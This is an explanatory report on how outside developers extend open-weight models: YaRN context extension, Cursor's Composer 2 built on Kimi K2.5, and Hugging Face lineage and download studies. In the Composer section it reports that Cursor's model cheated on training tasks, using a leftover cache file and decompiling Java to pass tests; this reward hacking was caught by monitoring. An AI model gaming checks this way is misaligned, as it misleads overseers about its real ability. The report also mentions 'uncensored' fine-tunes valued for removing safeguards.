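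The memo's commercial prediction is harder to judge. Sernau said people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one of comparable quality existed, but free models have rarely matched the best restricted ones. Cursor, discussed below, charges for a model it built from free weights, so a free starting point doesn't rule out a paid product.

Sernau was right that people would want models they could run on their own machines. OpenAI's open-weight models store most of their weights at about 4 bits each, so the larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Hobbyists were doing something similar to LLaMA in March 2023, but OpenAI continued training with the quantisation already in place instead of simply compressing a finished model. The card says OpenAI developed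 the models with feedback from the open-source community, but that is too vague to trace to any particular change.

A couple of months after the memo leaked, Hassabis said in an interview reported by Roth that he thought it was real but disagreed with its conclusions. He did not believe open-source models would outpace Google, and he trusted the competitive instincts of its researchers to keep it ahead. The head of Google's AI work would be expected to say this, but the closed labs' continuing lead supports his view.

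### Teaching Llama to read longer texts

A model's context window is the longest text it can work with at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA's window was 2,048 tokens, a few pages of a book, and Llama 2's was 4,096. Anyone who wanted either model to summarise a long report had to find a way to extend the window.

The difficulty came from how the model tracks word order. LLaMA uses a scheme called rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which works like a set of 64 clock hands. They all start at twelve, and each turns by its own fixed angle with every token. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the fastest hand goes round in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. The model in effect compares the hand positions of two tokens to work out how far apart they are, using the fast hands for neighbouring words and the slow ones for passages that are pages apart.

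In a training text of 2,048 tokens, the slowest hand gets less than 4% of the way round. By token 8,000, it and many of the other hands point in directions that never occurred in training. The model then starts producing nonsense, rather than just losing the beginning of the text.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, found that the obvious remedy, training the model on longer texts, hardly worked. After more than 10,000 batches of training, the usable window had grown from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560.

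Chen and colleagues had more success by rescaling the positions. To fit 8,192 tokens into a window of 2,048, their method divides every position by four. The model then treats token 8,000 as if it were at position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. The model has never seen these fractional positions, but they lie between positions it knows, and a little fine-tuning is enough for it to adapt. With 1,000 training steps, they stretched the window to 32,768 tokens. To check that the model was using the extra text, they measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. On a collection of books, perplexity fell from 7.23 with a window of 2,048 tokens to 6.77 with 32,768.

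Chen and colleagues at Meta say that just before they published, they learned of a blog post by a developer called kaiokendev, who had used the same idea to stretch LLaMA's context window from 2,000 tokens to 8,000. People on Reddit and GitHub were already trying it out. Since Meta had arrived at the method independently, it would have had this improvement even if kaiokendev had never published.

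The next steps came from outside. Dividing every position by four slows all the clock hands equally, including the fast ones that tell neighbouring words apart, so the model's sense of local word order gets blurred. A Reddit user called bloc97 proposed slowing the slowest hand by the full amount, leaving the fastest alone, and treating the others in between. This only requires changing one number. The speed of hand d, counting from 0 to 63, is:

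speed = base^(−2d ÷ 128)

LLaMA's base is 10,000. To stretch the window by a factor s, bloc97 replaced it with:

new base = 10,000 × s^(128 ÷ 126)

For a fourfold stretch, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest hand has d = 0, so its speed is 1 whatever the base, while the slowest hand turns at exactly a quarter of its old speed. Another Reddit user, emozilla, suggested changing the stretch as the text grows, so that the model processes short texts exactly as before.

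The people behind these two posts then wrote up their ideas properly with two others. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, sorted the clock hands by how many times each goes round in the original window. For Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens and their recommended settings, this works out as follows:

- The 21 fastest hands go round more than 32 times. YaRN leaves them alone, because they only tell the model about nearby words.
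- The 18 slowest don't complete a single turn. YaRN slows them by the full stretch factor, so they never point anywhere new.
- The 25 in between get a mixture, closer to one treatment or the other depending on how many turns they make.

YaRN also sharpens the model's attention, which tends to spread too thinly when there are many more tokens than before. Peng and colleagues found by trial that multiplying the attention scores by (0.1 × ln s + 1)² corrected this well for various Llama models. For a sixteenfold stretch (s = 16), the multiplier is about 1.63.

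This work was cheap. Peng and colleagues stretched the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens in 384 hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly $770 at $2 an hour. By their count, Meta had used 640 hours to reach 16,000 tokens in its first paper, and 6,400 hours to reach about 100,000 with Code Llama, its model for programming. These aren't strict comparisons, because Meta may have wanted more from the Code Llama training than a longer window. The work was also quick. Meta's paper came out in June 2023, and the YaRN paper was out by September.

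The stretched models could handle longer texts but lost some ability on ordinary short tasks. They had good perplexity at 128,000 tokens, though Peng and colleagues measured it on only ten documents. Peng and colleagues describe the loss on short tasks as minimal, and on most tests it was. But the 13-billion-weight model's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, dropped from 55.8 to 51.9, which someone who never needed long texts would have noticed.

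### Which labs used YaRN

DeepSeek gives the most detail. After the main training of its V3 model, it applied YaRN and trained for two further phases of 1,000 steps each, extending the context window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report cites the YaRN paper. DeepSeek also used the same thresholds of 1 and 32 turns and the same formula for sharpening attention that Peng and colleagues had recommended for Llama, even though its attention layers work differently, which is strong evidence that the lab took up an outsider's method.

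The outsiders supplied the method, but DeepSeek still had to do a lot of work to apply it at a much larger scale. Its batch sizes imply about 63 billion tokens of training in each phase, for a total some fifty times what Peng and colleagues had used for their longest-context model.

The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) also lists DeepSeek's V2, V2.5 and R1 as models that use YaRN. OpenAI used it to extend the context window of its open-weight models to 131,072 tokens. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's original training included YaRN, with a window of up to 64,000 tokens.

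There is less evidence for Alibaba's Qwen models. Peng and colleagues say that Qwen 7B adopted emozilla's earlier method, but according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 lack native YaRN support. Users can still add it themselves.

There is only one fairly good candidate for a method that Meta took back from the outsiders who had worked on its models. Peng and colleagues say that Code Llama used bloc97's method by raising the base to 1 million. But Meta called this "adjusted base frequency", and the idea is simple enough that its researchers could have thought of it themselves. They had already come up with the rescaling of positions in the same month as a hobbyist did.

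DeepSeek and OpenAI, the two big labs that certainly gained from YaRN, were Meta's competitors, though Sernau had expected the benefits to go to the company that owned the architecture. Models other than Llama also used RoPE, so a method made for one of them could work for the others. Meta would have gained more from an improvement that fitted only its own models, but an outsider who wants many users has little reason to make one.

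Nobody controlled the whole process. Meta could not decide who used the work done on its models. Once Peng and colleagues published their code, they had no say in which models it went into or what people did with those models. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it cannot revoke access to its published weights.

### Cursor's Composer 2

By 2026, some outside developers were large companies. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, launched its Composer 2 model in March of that year. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

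Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model in two stages. In the first, Cursor continued the model's ordinary training, in which it learns to predict the next token, on a large collection of mostly code. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each programming problem several times, with the same tools that Cursor's customers use, and Cursor adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The production run for this stage used graphics processors in three regions of the world and cost far more than the $300 spent on training Vicuna.

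Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 from the same copy of Kimi K2.5 and put its own share of the computing power at 85%, according to The Decoder. If Moonshot's training accounts for the other 15%, Cursor had by then used between five and six times as much as Moonshot.

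These are Cursor's own figures, and it published the first of them while facing criticism for not having mentioned Moonshot. Cursor can measure the computing power it used but probably had to estimate how much Moonshot used. The share also matters legally because, under European guidance, computing power determines when someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's duties.

The scores give a different impression of who contributed what:

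| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

CursorBench shows the largest gain, but Cursor built it from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 for that setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks models to fix bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 barely beats the score Moonshot had reported for the original, and Cursor calls the two similar. Terminal-Bench is the best evidence of added capability, because neither company controls the test and Composer 2 beats even Moonshot's figure by almost 11 points.

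Cursor also makes a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning taught Composer 2 to solve some problems it couldn't solve before. Some researchers think this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. One test is to let the model try each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Cursor found that this score rose during training along with the average score, which suggests that the model did learn to solve new problems. But Cursor compared points within its own training run and used its own tasks, so it would be good for somebody else to repeat the test.

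Cursor set out to build a model specialized in programming and tested whether it was better at that. These three scores give no reason to think Composer 2 is better than Kimi K2.5 at history or medicine, and spending three times the computing power on code could well have made it worse at them.

### What Moonshot got in return

Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. In the same statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot therefore probably earned some money, and it certainly gained publicity.

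It also got Cursor's technical report, which explains several fixes in enough detail for another lab to try them. One is for models that, like Kimi, send each token to a few specialised parts called experts. During reinforcement learning, the program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights can round numbers slightly differently and then send the same token to different experts, which makes the training signal noisy. Building on earlier work by others, Cursor records which experts the first program used and makes the second program use most of the same ones.

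Moonshot could use this method, and might benefit more than most because it suits Moonshot's architecture. Nothing in Moonshot's or Cursor's statements shows that it did. The return on Kimi K2.5 that can be confirmed is commercial, and Moonshot could have earned that by selling access to a closed model.

Cursor's reliance on Moonshot's model may not last. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. An outside developer that learns enough from a lab's model can become the lab's competitor. Moonshot helped Cursor move in that direction, though Cursor might have managed without it.

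### Who could see what Composer was

Cursor's launch announcement didn't tell customers that they were using a Chinese model underneath. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own machine, where he could read the model's name. Cursor then confirmed it, and its technical report names Kimi K2.5. The discovery might have taken much longer if Cursor had given the model a less revealing internal name.

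A customer fixing a website may not care where the base model came from, but a government department might have rules about it, and a security researcher who had found a weakness in Kimi K2.5 would want to know which other products could share it. Moonshot knew about the partnership and could have told them. Models built without a partnership are more worrying, because the upstream lab may know no more than the public does.

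Later training can also introduce behaviour that the original lab could not have seen. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor created many artificial tasks. In one kind, it removed a feature from a program and had the model write it again, with tests to check the result. The model found ways to cheat. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct software it was supposed to do without. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools.

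This cheating is fairly innocent, and Kimi K2.5 may already have had the same tendency. But Cursor chose the tasks, set the rewards and watched the training, so it was in a far better position than Moonshot to notice and address the problem. Moonshot could have tested its own model for a general willingness to cheat, but not for the effect of tasks that didn't exist yet.

### PyTorch and the software around it

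The same papers also show outside work spreading through shared software, where it is easier to trace. Meta's researchers and Peng and colleagues each used PyTorch to extend LLaMA's context window, and OpenAI used it to train its open-weight models. Cursor built its training system on PyTorch and Ray, a program for spreading work over many machines, and Rush thanks the teams behind both in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

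All four also used a version of Flash Attention, or in Cursor's case helped write one. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 131,072 tokens can require up to 17 billion comparisons each time it runs. Writing all the results to memory at once would be slow and take an enormous amount of space. Flash Attention instead works through them in small blocks and keeps only what is needed.

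Cursor and the engineering firm Colfax wrote a part of Flash Attention 4 needed to train models whose attention layers have the dimensions DeepSeek uses. The project's maintainers merged it into the public version, so DeepSeek, or any other lab with layers of that shape, can now install it and use it the same afternoon. With YaRN, by contrast, DeepSeek had to run two extra phases of training to get the benefit. Cursor also released its routines for fast low-precision arithmetic through ThunderKittens, a project from a Stanford research group.

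Cursor had a selfish reason to contribute, as the users von Hippel describes usually do. It needed the code anyway, and once the maintainers merge it, other people will help keep it working. The maintainers kept control because they could read Cursor's code and reject it.

Cursor has shared some know-how that isn't software. For Composer 2.5 it used Muon, an optimiser (the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training text). Muon takes a running average of the recent corrections to a table of weights and evens it out, so that a few strong directions of change don't dominate the weaker ones. This is demanding for a very large model, because the tables are split across many processors and Muon needs each table whole. Cursor explains how to gather the pieces while the processors do other work, and says that an optimiser step on its trillion-weight model takes 0.2 seconds.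 A competitor could save some weeks of trial and error by reading this.

Shared software also affects which outside ideas catch on. Peng and colleagues mention a rival method, ReRoPE, whose inventor claimed that it could handle texts of any length without further training. They left it out of their comparison partly because it didn't work with Flash Attention 2 and had to calculate attention twice. YaRN changes only the angles used to encode position and the length of the rotated vectors (longer vectors raise the attention scores). A program calculates both in advance, so a lab could adopt YaRN without changing its attention code. This fits Zuckerberg's argument that a common standard attracts improvements, but the standard here was a position scheme and a piece of free software, and Meta didn't need to publish any weights to use them.

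### What the successes leave out

Cases like YaRN show that an outsider's work can reach a major lab's model. They don't show how often this happens, because people write about the methods that spread. For every bloc97, there may have been dozens of Reddit users with a clever trick for LLaMA that failed on the next model or that no lab ever read about. Sernau's timeline has the same problem, since it lists about a dozen impressive releases from seven weeks and none of the failures. A reader could easily conclude that everything outsiders tried had worked.

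The cases also don't show how much of a lab's progress came from outside. That depends on what the lab would have done otherwise. Without YaRN, DeepSeek could have used Meta's way of rescaling positions, or bloc97's first method. Peng and colleagues say theirs needs 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier ones. If extending the context window takes 1% of a lab's training budget with YaRN, an older method would take 2.5%, so the outsiders would have saved the lab 1.5% of its budget. That is well worth the effort of reading a paper, but it's a small part of what makes a new model better than the last one.

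The estimate would change if the older methods could not have reached 128,000 tokens at an acceptable quality, because a model that can read a whole book has uses that a model limited to a chapter lacks. To find out, somebody would have to train the same large model with and without the outsiders' method, and labs rarely spend money on training a worse model just to answer a historical question.

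The public record is also biased in the other direction, because it misses outside methods that labs use without disclosing them. DeepSeek and OpenAI mentioned YaRN in reports on models whose weights they were publishing, so anyone could have found it in the settings. A lab that keeps its model closed can use outside methods without telling anyone, and nearly all of the most capable models of the past three years have been closed.

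## Studies of who builds on whom

Four recent studies cover far more models and developers than the case histories of YaRN and Composer 2. Two use data on nearly every public model on Hugging Face, one uses interviews with developers, and one examines a Reddit forum where people discuss running models on their own machines. The studies show fairly well who copies whose models, but they are less useful for judging whether the copies are better than the originals, because none of the researchers tested the models.

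### Family trees of models

A developer who uploads a modified model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of the model it came from. The tag also records whether the new model is a fine-tune, a quantised copy, a merge or an adapter (a separate add-on, such as a LoRA). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the tags of 1.86 million public models to build family trees.

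The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. IBM's original has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. Sixteen of these have no descendants. The other two, both fine-tunes, lead to the remaining 128 models over several more generations. A quantised copy usually has no descendants, because people make one to run the model and would go back to the original to train it further.

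The trees suggest that open developers mostly don't stack improvements on top of each other's work, although Sernau predicted in his Google memo that they would keep doing so. Of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a declared parent, 40,922 (21%) had a parent that was itself a fine-tune. Some chains run to nearly 40 generations, but only 10,965 models (6%) were three or more fine-tuning steps from the start of their tree. Even the 21% probably overstates how much outsiders build on other outsiders, because labs often publish a base model together with their own chat version. A developer who fine-tunes the chat version is then two steps down the tree after only one outside change.

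All of this depends on developers filling in the tags. If someone fine-tunes Llama and leaves out the tag, the result looks like an original model. Laufer and colleagues also had to treat different sizes of the same release as separate families, so two of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights, count as unrelated. Real families must be larger than the ones in the data, though it's hard to say by how much.

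### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues measured how much related models resemble each other by comparing the words in their metadata, giving more weight to rare words. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. If each developer made random changes, the parent would be the closer match, so developers must be changing many of the same things in the same direction.

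This resemblance is in the models' metadata, and part of it may come from popular fine-tuning programs that write the same tags into every model they produce. Two models with almost identical metadata could still differ greatly in what they can do.

In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000 cases, the child model had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes went from a restrictive licence to a looser one. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement and bans some uses, including sexual chatbots. When developers replaced it, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences that don't ban particular uses.

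Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than they fear legal action. Some may not have read Google's terms. Whatever the legal effect of the new label, the next person to download the model sees a page that doesn't mention Google's conditions, so Google has lost some practical control over how people use its work.

A derivative's model card, which describes what the model is for and how its developer made it, is also about half as long on average as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase like "automatically generated". A sparse card hardly matters for a quantised copy that links to the original, but a fine-tune has new training data and perhaps new faults, and only its developer can describe them.

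Child models also list fewer languages than their parents, and the languages they keep tend to include English. This might mean that fine-tuning makes models worse at other languages, or only that developers who tested a model in English didn't want to claim it worked in languages they hadn't tested. The metadata isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Where the downloads go

The family trees give a model that nobody uses the same weight as Llama. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures downloads instead. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This removed more than a million models, or 55% of those on the site, but only 2.4% of the downloads. Almost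 half of all downloads went to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the models on the site.

Earlier research cited by Linåker and colleagues found downloads even more concentrated, with 1% of models getting 99% of them. The two results can't both hold for the same data, because the 45% of models that Longpre and colleagues kept received only 97.6% of downloads. The studies probably differ because they covered different periods and counted differently. Both show that most models on Hugging Face get very few downloads.

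The people who publish the popular ones have changed a great deal. These are shares of downloads by type of publisher:

| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

A lot of what outsiders publish is the companies' work in a different format, so high download counts don't show that outsiders have overtaken the companies. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the most downloads of any publisher, with 16.4%, compared with 14.2% for DeepSeek and Qwen combined. lmstudio-community specialises in repackaging models that other people trained, for example by quantising them. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for more than 22% of downloads.

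Repackaging lets people run a model they otherwise couldn't, which helps them and the lab's reputation a lot, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

Individual users can also rank high without training much. Over the whole period, a developer called Bingsu had 5.3% of downloads, ahead of Meta's "Facebook" account, which had 4.6%. Bingsu's share came entirely from two models for finding things in images. One of them, yolo-world-mirror, is a copy of somebody else's model, as its name implies.

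The figures by country are hard to interpret for the same reason. China had 17.1% of downloads of models from the most recent year and the United States 15.8%, whereas before late 2022 Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had 40% to 60% of all downloads. But more than half of the recent downloads aren't assigned to any country, because the models came from unaffiliated individuals (33.8%) or from international and online groups (23.8%). For example, a Qwen model downloaded from lmstudio-community doesn't count towards China's share. China's lead over the United States as a source of the underlying models could therefore be larger or smaller than these numbers suggest.

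Most of these downloads also have little to do with frontier models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost 7,000 times larger. The mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of users download enormous models. But the typical download is a small model for a job like sorting text or recognising speech, and patterns among people who use those may not hold for the few who can afford to modify something like Kimi.

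### How much of this is outside work

Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to read the documentation for the 2,875 most popular models and record whether each came from another model. Supervised fine-tunes, which learn from examples of good answers, received 21% of downloads. Models made by continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes the original training on new text, received 16%, and quantised models received 4%. Models modified two or more times received 7%, though that figure needs some caution because the paper's separate figures for second-round methods add up to 16%.

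The 21% and 16% include an unknown amount of the labs' own work, so they don't measure what outsiders contributed. The annotators' instructions counted any model made from another model's weights as a derivative, even if the same lab made both. DeepSeek's R1, which had the most downloads of any model from the most recent year, is a derivative under this definition because DeepSeek made it by training its own V3 further. Someone could measure the labs' share by going through the same 2,875 models and checking whether the parent and the child have the same developer, which seems quite feasible.

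Longpre and colleagues also report that licences with use restrictions are replacing open ones, though their own numbers support this only weakly. Licences with an acceptable-use policy covered 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025, while open licences covered 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025. The share of downloads going to models with no documented licence grew much more, from 17.3% in the period up to 2022 to 31.2% in 2025. Some labs, such as Meta with Llama, also require people to accept conditions or share their details before downloading a model, but these models still had only a few per cent of downloads.

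The share of downloads going to models with public training data also fell, from 79.3% up to 2022 to 39.8% in 2025. The drop is real, but the method may exaggerate it. For a derivative, the annotators considered only the data its developer had added, and if the developer mentioned none, they recorded the data as undisclosed. A quantised copy of a fully open model could therefore be recorded this way even though its developer had used no new data. Quantised models grew from nothing to 12.2% of downloads over the same period, so this could account for some of the drop.

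### What the platform data miss

Hugging Face can record that somebody downloaded a model but not what they did with it. A bank that downloads Llama once and serves a million customers with it counts as one download, while an automated test that fetches the same model every morning counts as 365 a year. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, which automatically downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. To reduce this problem, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old in much of their analysis. This removes many automated downloads, but also downloads by people who still use those models.

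Private work is a bigger gap. Neither dataset would include an expensive project like Cursor's Composer 2, or the models that Ramp and EY tuned. Both datasets also leave out public models that developers had deleted before the researchers collected the data.

The public data therefore probably make outside work look cheaper and more amateur than it is. They may also make it look more widely spread among developers, since one well-funded company can use more computing power on a model than thousands of hobbyists use on theirs. Nobody outside the companies that fine-tune models privately knows how much of this work there is.

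The counts also end in the summer of 2025, before Moonshot, Amazon and Meta released the open-weight models that people were using in late 2026. The exact market shares have almost certainly changed. The tendency for a few models to get nearly all the attention seems more durable, because it had already lasted through several generations of models.

### Who contributes at each stage

Interviews can reveal work that never appears on a download page. Linåker and colleagues spoke to 17 developers from 14 projects, including Meta's Llama, several national language models and Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages. The researchers started from popular models on Hugging Face and added community projects they already knew about. This gave them a good variety of projects, but they can't estimate from it how common collaboration is. The developers were also describing their own work,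 and people who run open projects tend to think well of openness.

Few outsiders take part in the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Pretraining takes rare skills, and some companies treat their methods as trade secrets. A developer at the SpeakLeash Foundation, which makes the Polish model Bielik, doubted that Poland had many more people who could do this work. Outsiders help with this stage in other ways, such as by providing text in their own languages, tests and access to computers. SpeakLeash trained Bielik at a Polish supercomputing centre. The non-profit arm of Cohere, a start-up, drew more than 3,000 contributors to Aya, its project to cover 101 languages.

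In the next stage, post-training, labs teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they do most of this work themselves. One exception was Hugging Face, which gave some start-ups an unfinished version of its SmolLM model and used their feedback before releasing the final one. Labs also rely on outsiders' benchmarks at this stage, because no lab can write a test for everything.

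After a model is released, more organizations take part in developing it. AI Singapore built models for Southeast Asian languages on top of Llama and Gemma, and companies in Thailand and Indonesia then adapted AI Singapore's models. The Indonesian company GoTo made a customer service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese as well as Indonesian. This is more convincing evidence of added capability than a high download ranking, because the assistant has to work for customers who speak those languages, but the interviews don't include test scores.

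The developers' motives fit Lerner and Tirole's theory quite well. SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, wanted a model that understood Thai culture, and one of its developers also said nobody would know how good a private model was. BAAI, a Chinese research institute, found that open work helped it recruit people who might otherwise have gone to industry. Others wanted to advance their careers, save money by starting from an existing model, or give something back to the taxpayers who had funded them.

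None of this gives outsiders much authority. Meta made Llama and Hugging Face made SmolLM with little outside collaboration before release, and both companies are free to ignore users' requests. Even EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that grew out of an online community, keeps the final decision on its two main software libraries, because thousands of people rely on one of them and a careless change could break their work. Access can also be unequal. An engineer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, said he couldn't apply for the Llama licence because his identity documents placed him in mainland China.

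### How hobbyists fill the gaps

Some of the most active outside developers meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's first model. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, chose the relevant topics and read the posts with the most comments. One researcher coded all the posts they read, discussing the coding regularly with the others. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another, so it isn't clear exactly how much they read.

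Often, somebody on the forum publishes something useful but unfinished, other members complain about what's missing, and a few of them supply it. For example, one member posted WizardVicunaLM, a model fine-tuned with a new method, in only one size. Commenters asked for other sizes, and several members then donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in quantised form.

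Developers would post quantised (compressed) versions of models without measuring how much worse they were than the originals, so users had to guess whether a 4-bit file was good enough. After one member began comparing compression methods, others added results for versions at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits, which made the comparison more reliable than any one of them could have made it alone.

Other repairs turned into lasting tools. Many members ran their models with llama.cpp, the program that Gerganov began when he got LLaMA working on his MacBook. Updates made such programs faster but sometimes stopped them from reading older model files. Forum members backed a new file format, GGUF, meant to end the constant changes, and one member made KoboldCpp, a separate version of llama.cpp that prioritized stability. Another member built AutoRAG after a discussion of how hard it was to compare systems that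 look up documents before answering a question. These tools work with many models, so they can stay useful after a particular fine-tune becomes obsolete. Companies now use llama.cpp in commercial products.

Lee and colleagues chose busy discussions, which are more likely to end with someone fixing the problem. A tool that nobody replied to had little chance of entering their sample. Many of the gaps they describe were in things that forum members had made, and it would be unfair to blame a lab for those. The researchers do argue that labs leave too much basic work to users, and that labs should test quantised versions themselves and make new models compatible with popular programs from the first day. They expect this would give volunteers more time for original work. That sounds right, though some volunteers may prefer fixing file formats to more ambitious projects.

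Some forum members value "uncensored" fine-tunes, which refuse fewer requests, for writing horror stories or erotic role-play. Such a model can be popular without being better at anything than the original. The users Lee and colleagues describe saw the lab's loss of control over its safeguards as an advantage.

### What gets back to the lab

Family trees of models show almost nothing about what a lab takes back from outside developers. DeepSeek used YaRN but none of Peng and colleagues' weights, so no tag connects the two groups' models. Hugging Face also doesn't record parentage when a lab uses an outsider's data or fixes a fault an outsider reported.

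The interviews are more helpful, and they suggest that labs learn little through the usual feedback channels. Developers told Linåker and colleagues that feedback was valuable but came mostly when something had gone wrong. Labs have little direct contact with the people who make derivatives. According to earlier research that the paper cites, users who comment on a model's Hugging Face page often ask for documentation, help or wider access and seldom offer improvements, so a lab might learn mainly that its instructions were confusing.

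Direct partnerships seem to work better. AI Singapore has worked with both Meta's Llama team and Google's Gemma team, and it is helping Google Research collect and transcribe speech in Southeast Asian languages, data that Google would find hard to gather by itself. People can carry knowledge too. Contributors to the BigScience project later took its code and techniques to Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face, which had coordinated the project, used what it learned to improve its site and software.

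Two outside researchers, Land and Bartolo, studied "glitch tokens", which can make a model behave very strangely when they appear in a prompt. Developers choose a fixed vocabulary of tokens before training, and some of these may hardly ever occur in the training text, so the model never learns what to do with them. Ai2, an American research institute, hadn't asked for the work and received no code from it, but a developer there said it led to a line of research on vocabulary and training stability that improved Ai2's models.

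Because Ai2 publishes its training data, outsiders could check how often each token occurred in it. With Llama, they would have had to infer this from the model's behaviour. It is harder for outsiders to explain why a model fails when they have only its weights, and those explanations may be the most useful thing they can offer a lab that is about to train another model.

These are only a few examples from 14 projects, and nobody has tried to estimate what they were worth. Hugging Face has more than 190,000 declared fine-tunes, so very likely only a tiny fraction of outside models ever affect a lab's next model.

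## Experiments on how much capability can be added after release

The studies of Hugging Face couldn't show whether modified models were better than the originals, but other researchers have tested this and measured some very large improvements. Labs made many of those improvements themselves, though, and some of the older methods seem to help newer models less.

### Measuring improvements in training compute

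Ten extra points can be a small improvement on one test and a remarkable one on another. This makes it hard to compare, say, a calculator that helps a model with maths and a set of examples that helps it with coding. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

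C is the original model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. C′ is the training compute an unmodified model would need to match the modified model's score. If a model with a calculator matches a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

One of their examples is Toolformer. Researchers at Meta took GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that EleutherAI had published, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The sums go like this:

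- Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.
- The fine-tuning used 2,000 batches of 128 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, or 262 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so this comes to 262 million × 6 billion × 6, or about 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than 0.1% of the original training.
- Training GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 times as much as GPT-J.

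Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. On another set of questions, it beat a model with about seven times its compute. It did not improve much at translation, even though it could use a translation tool. The gain from the same modification can therefore range from 1, meaning no improvement, to more than 20, depending on the task.

GPT-J and GPT-3 also differed in their design and training data, which could account for some of Toolformer's advantage.

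### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They analysed fourteen methods from other people's papers, in five groups: giving a model tools, changing the prompt, building a harness, choosing among several attempts at an answer, and fine-tuning on better data. These are some of their estimates:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
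|---|---|---:|---:|
| Toolformer: using a calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: browsing the web | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: reasoning step by step before answering | About 9 on some tests | None | 10 times |
| Verification: rating 100 attempts and submitting the best | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
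| LATS: an agent that tests and revises its own work | Over 10 on coding | None | 80 times |
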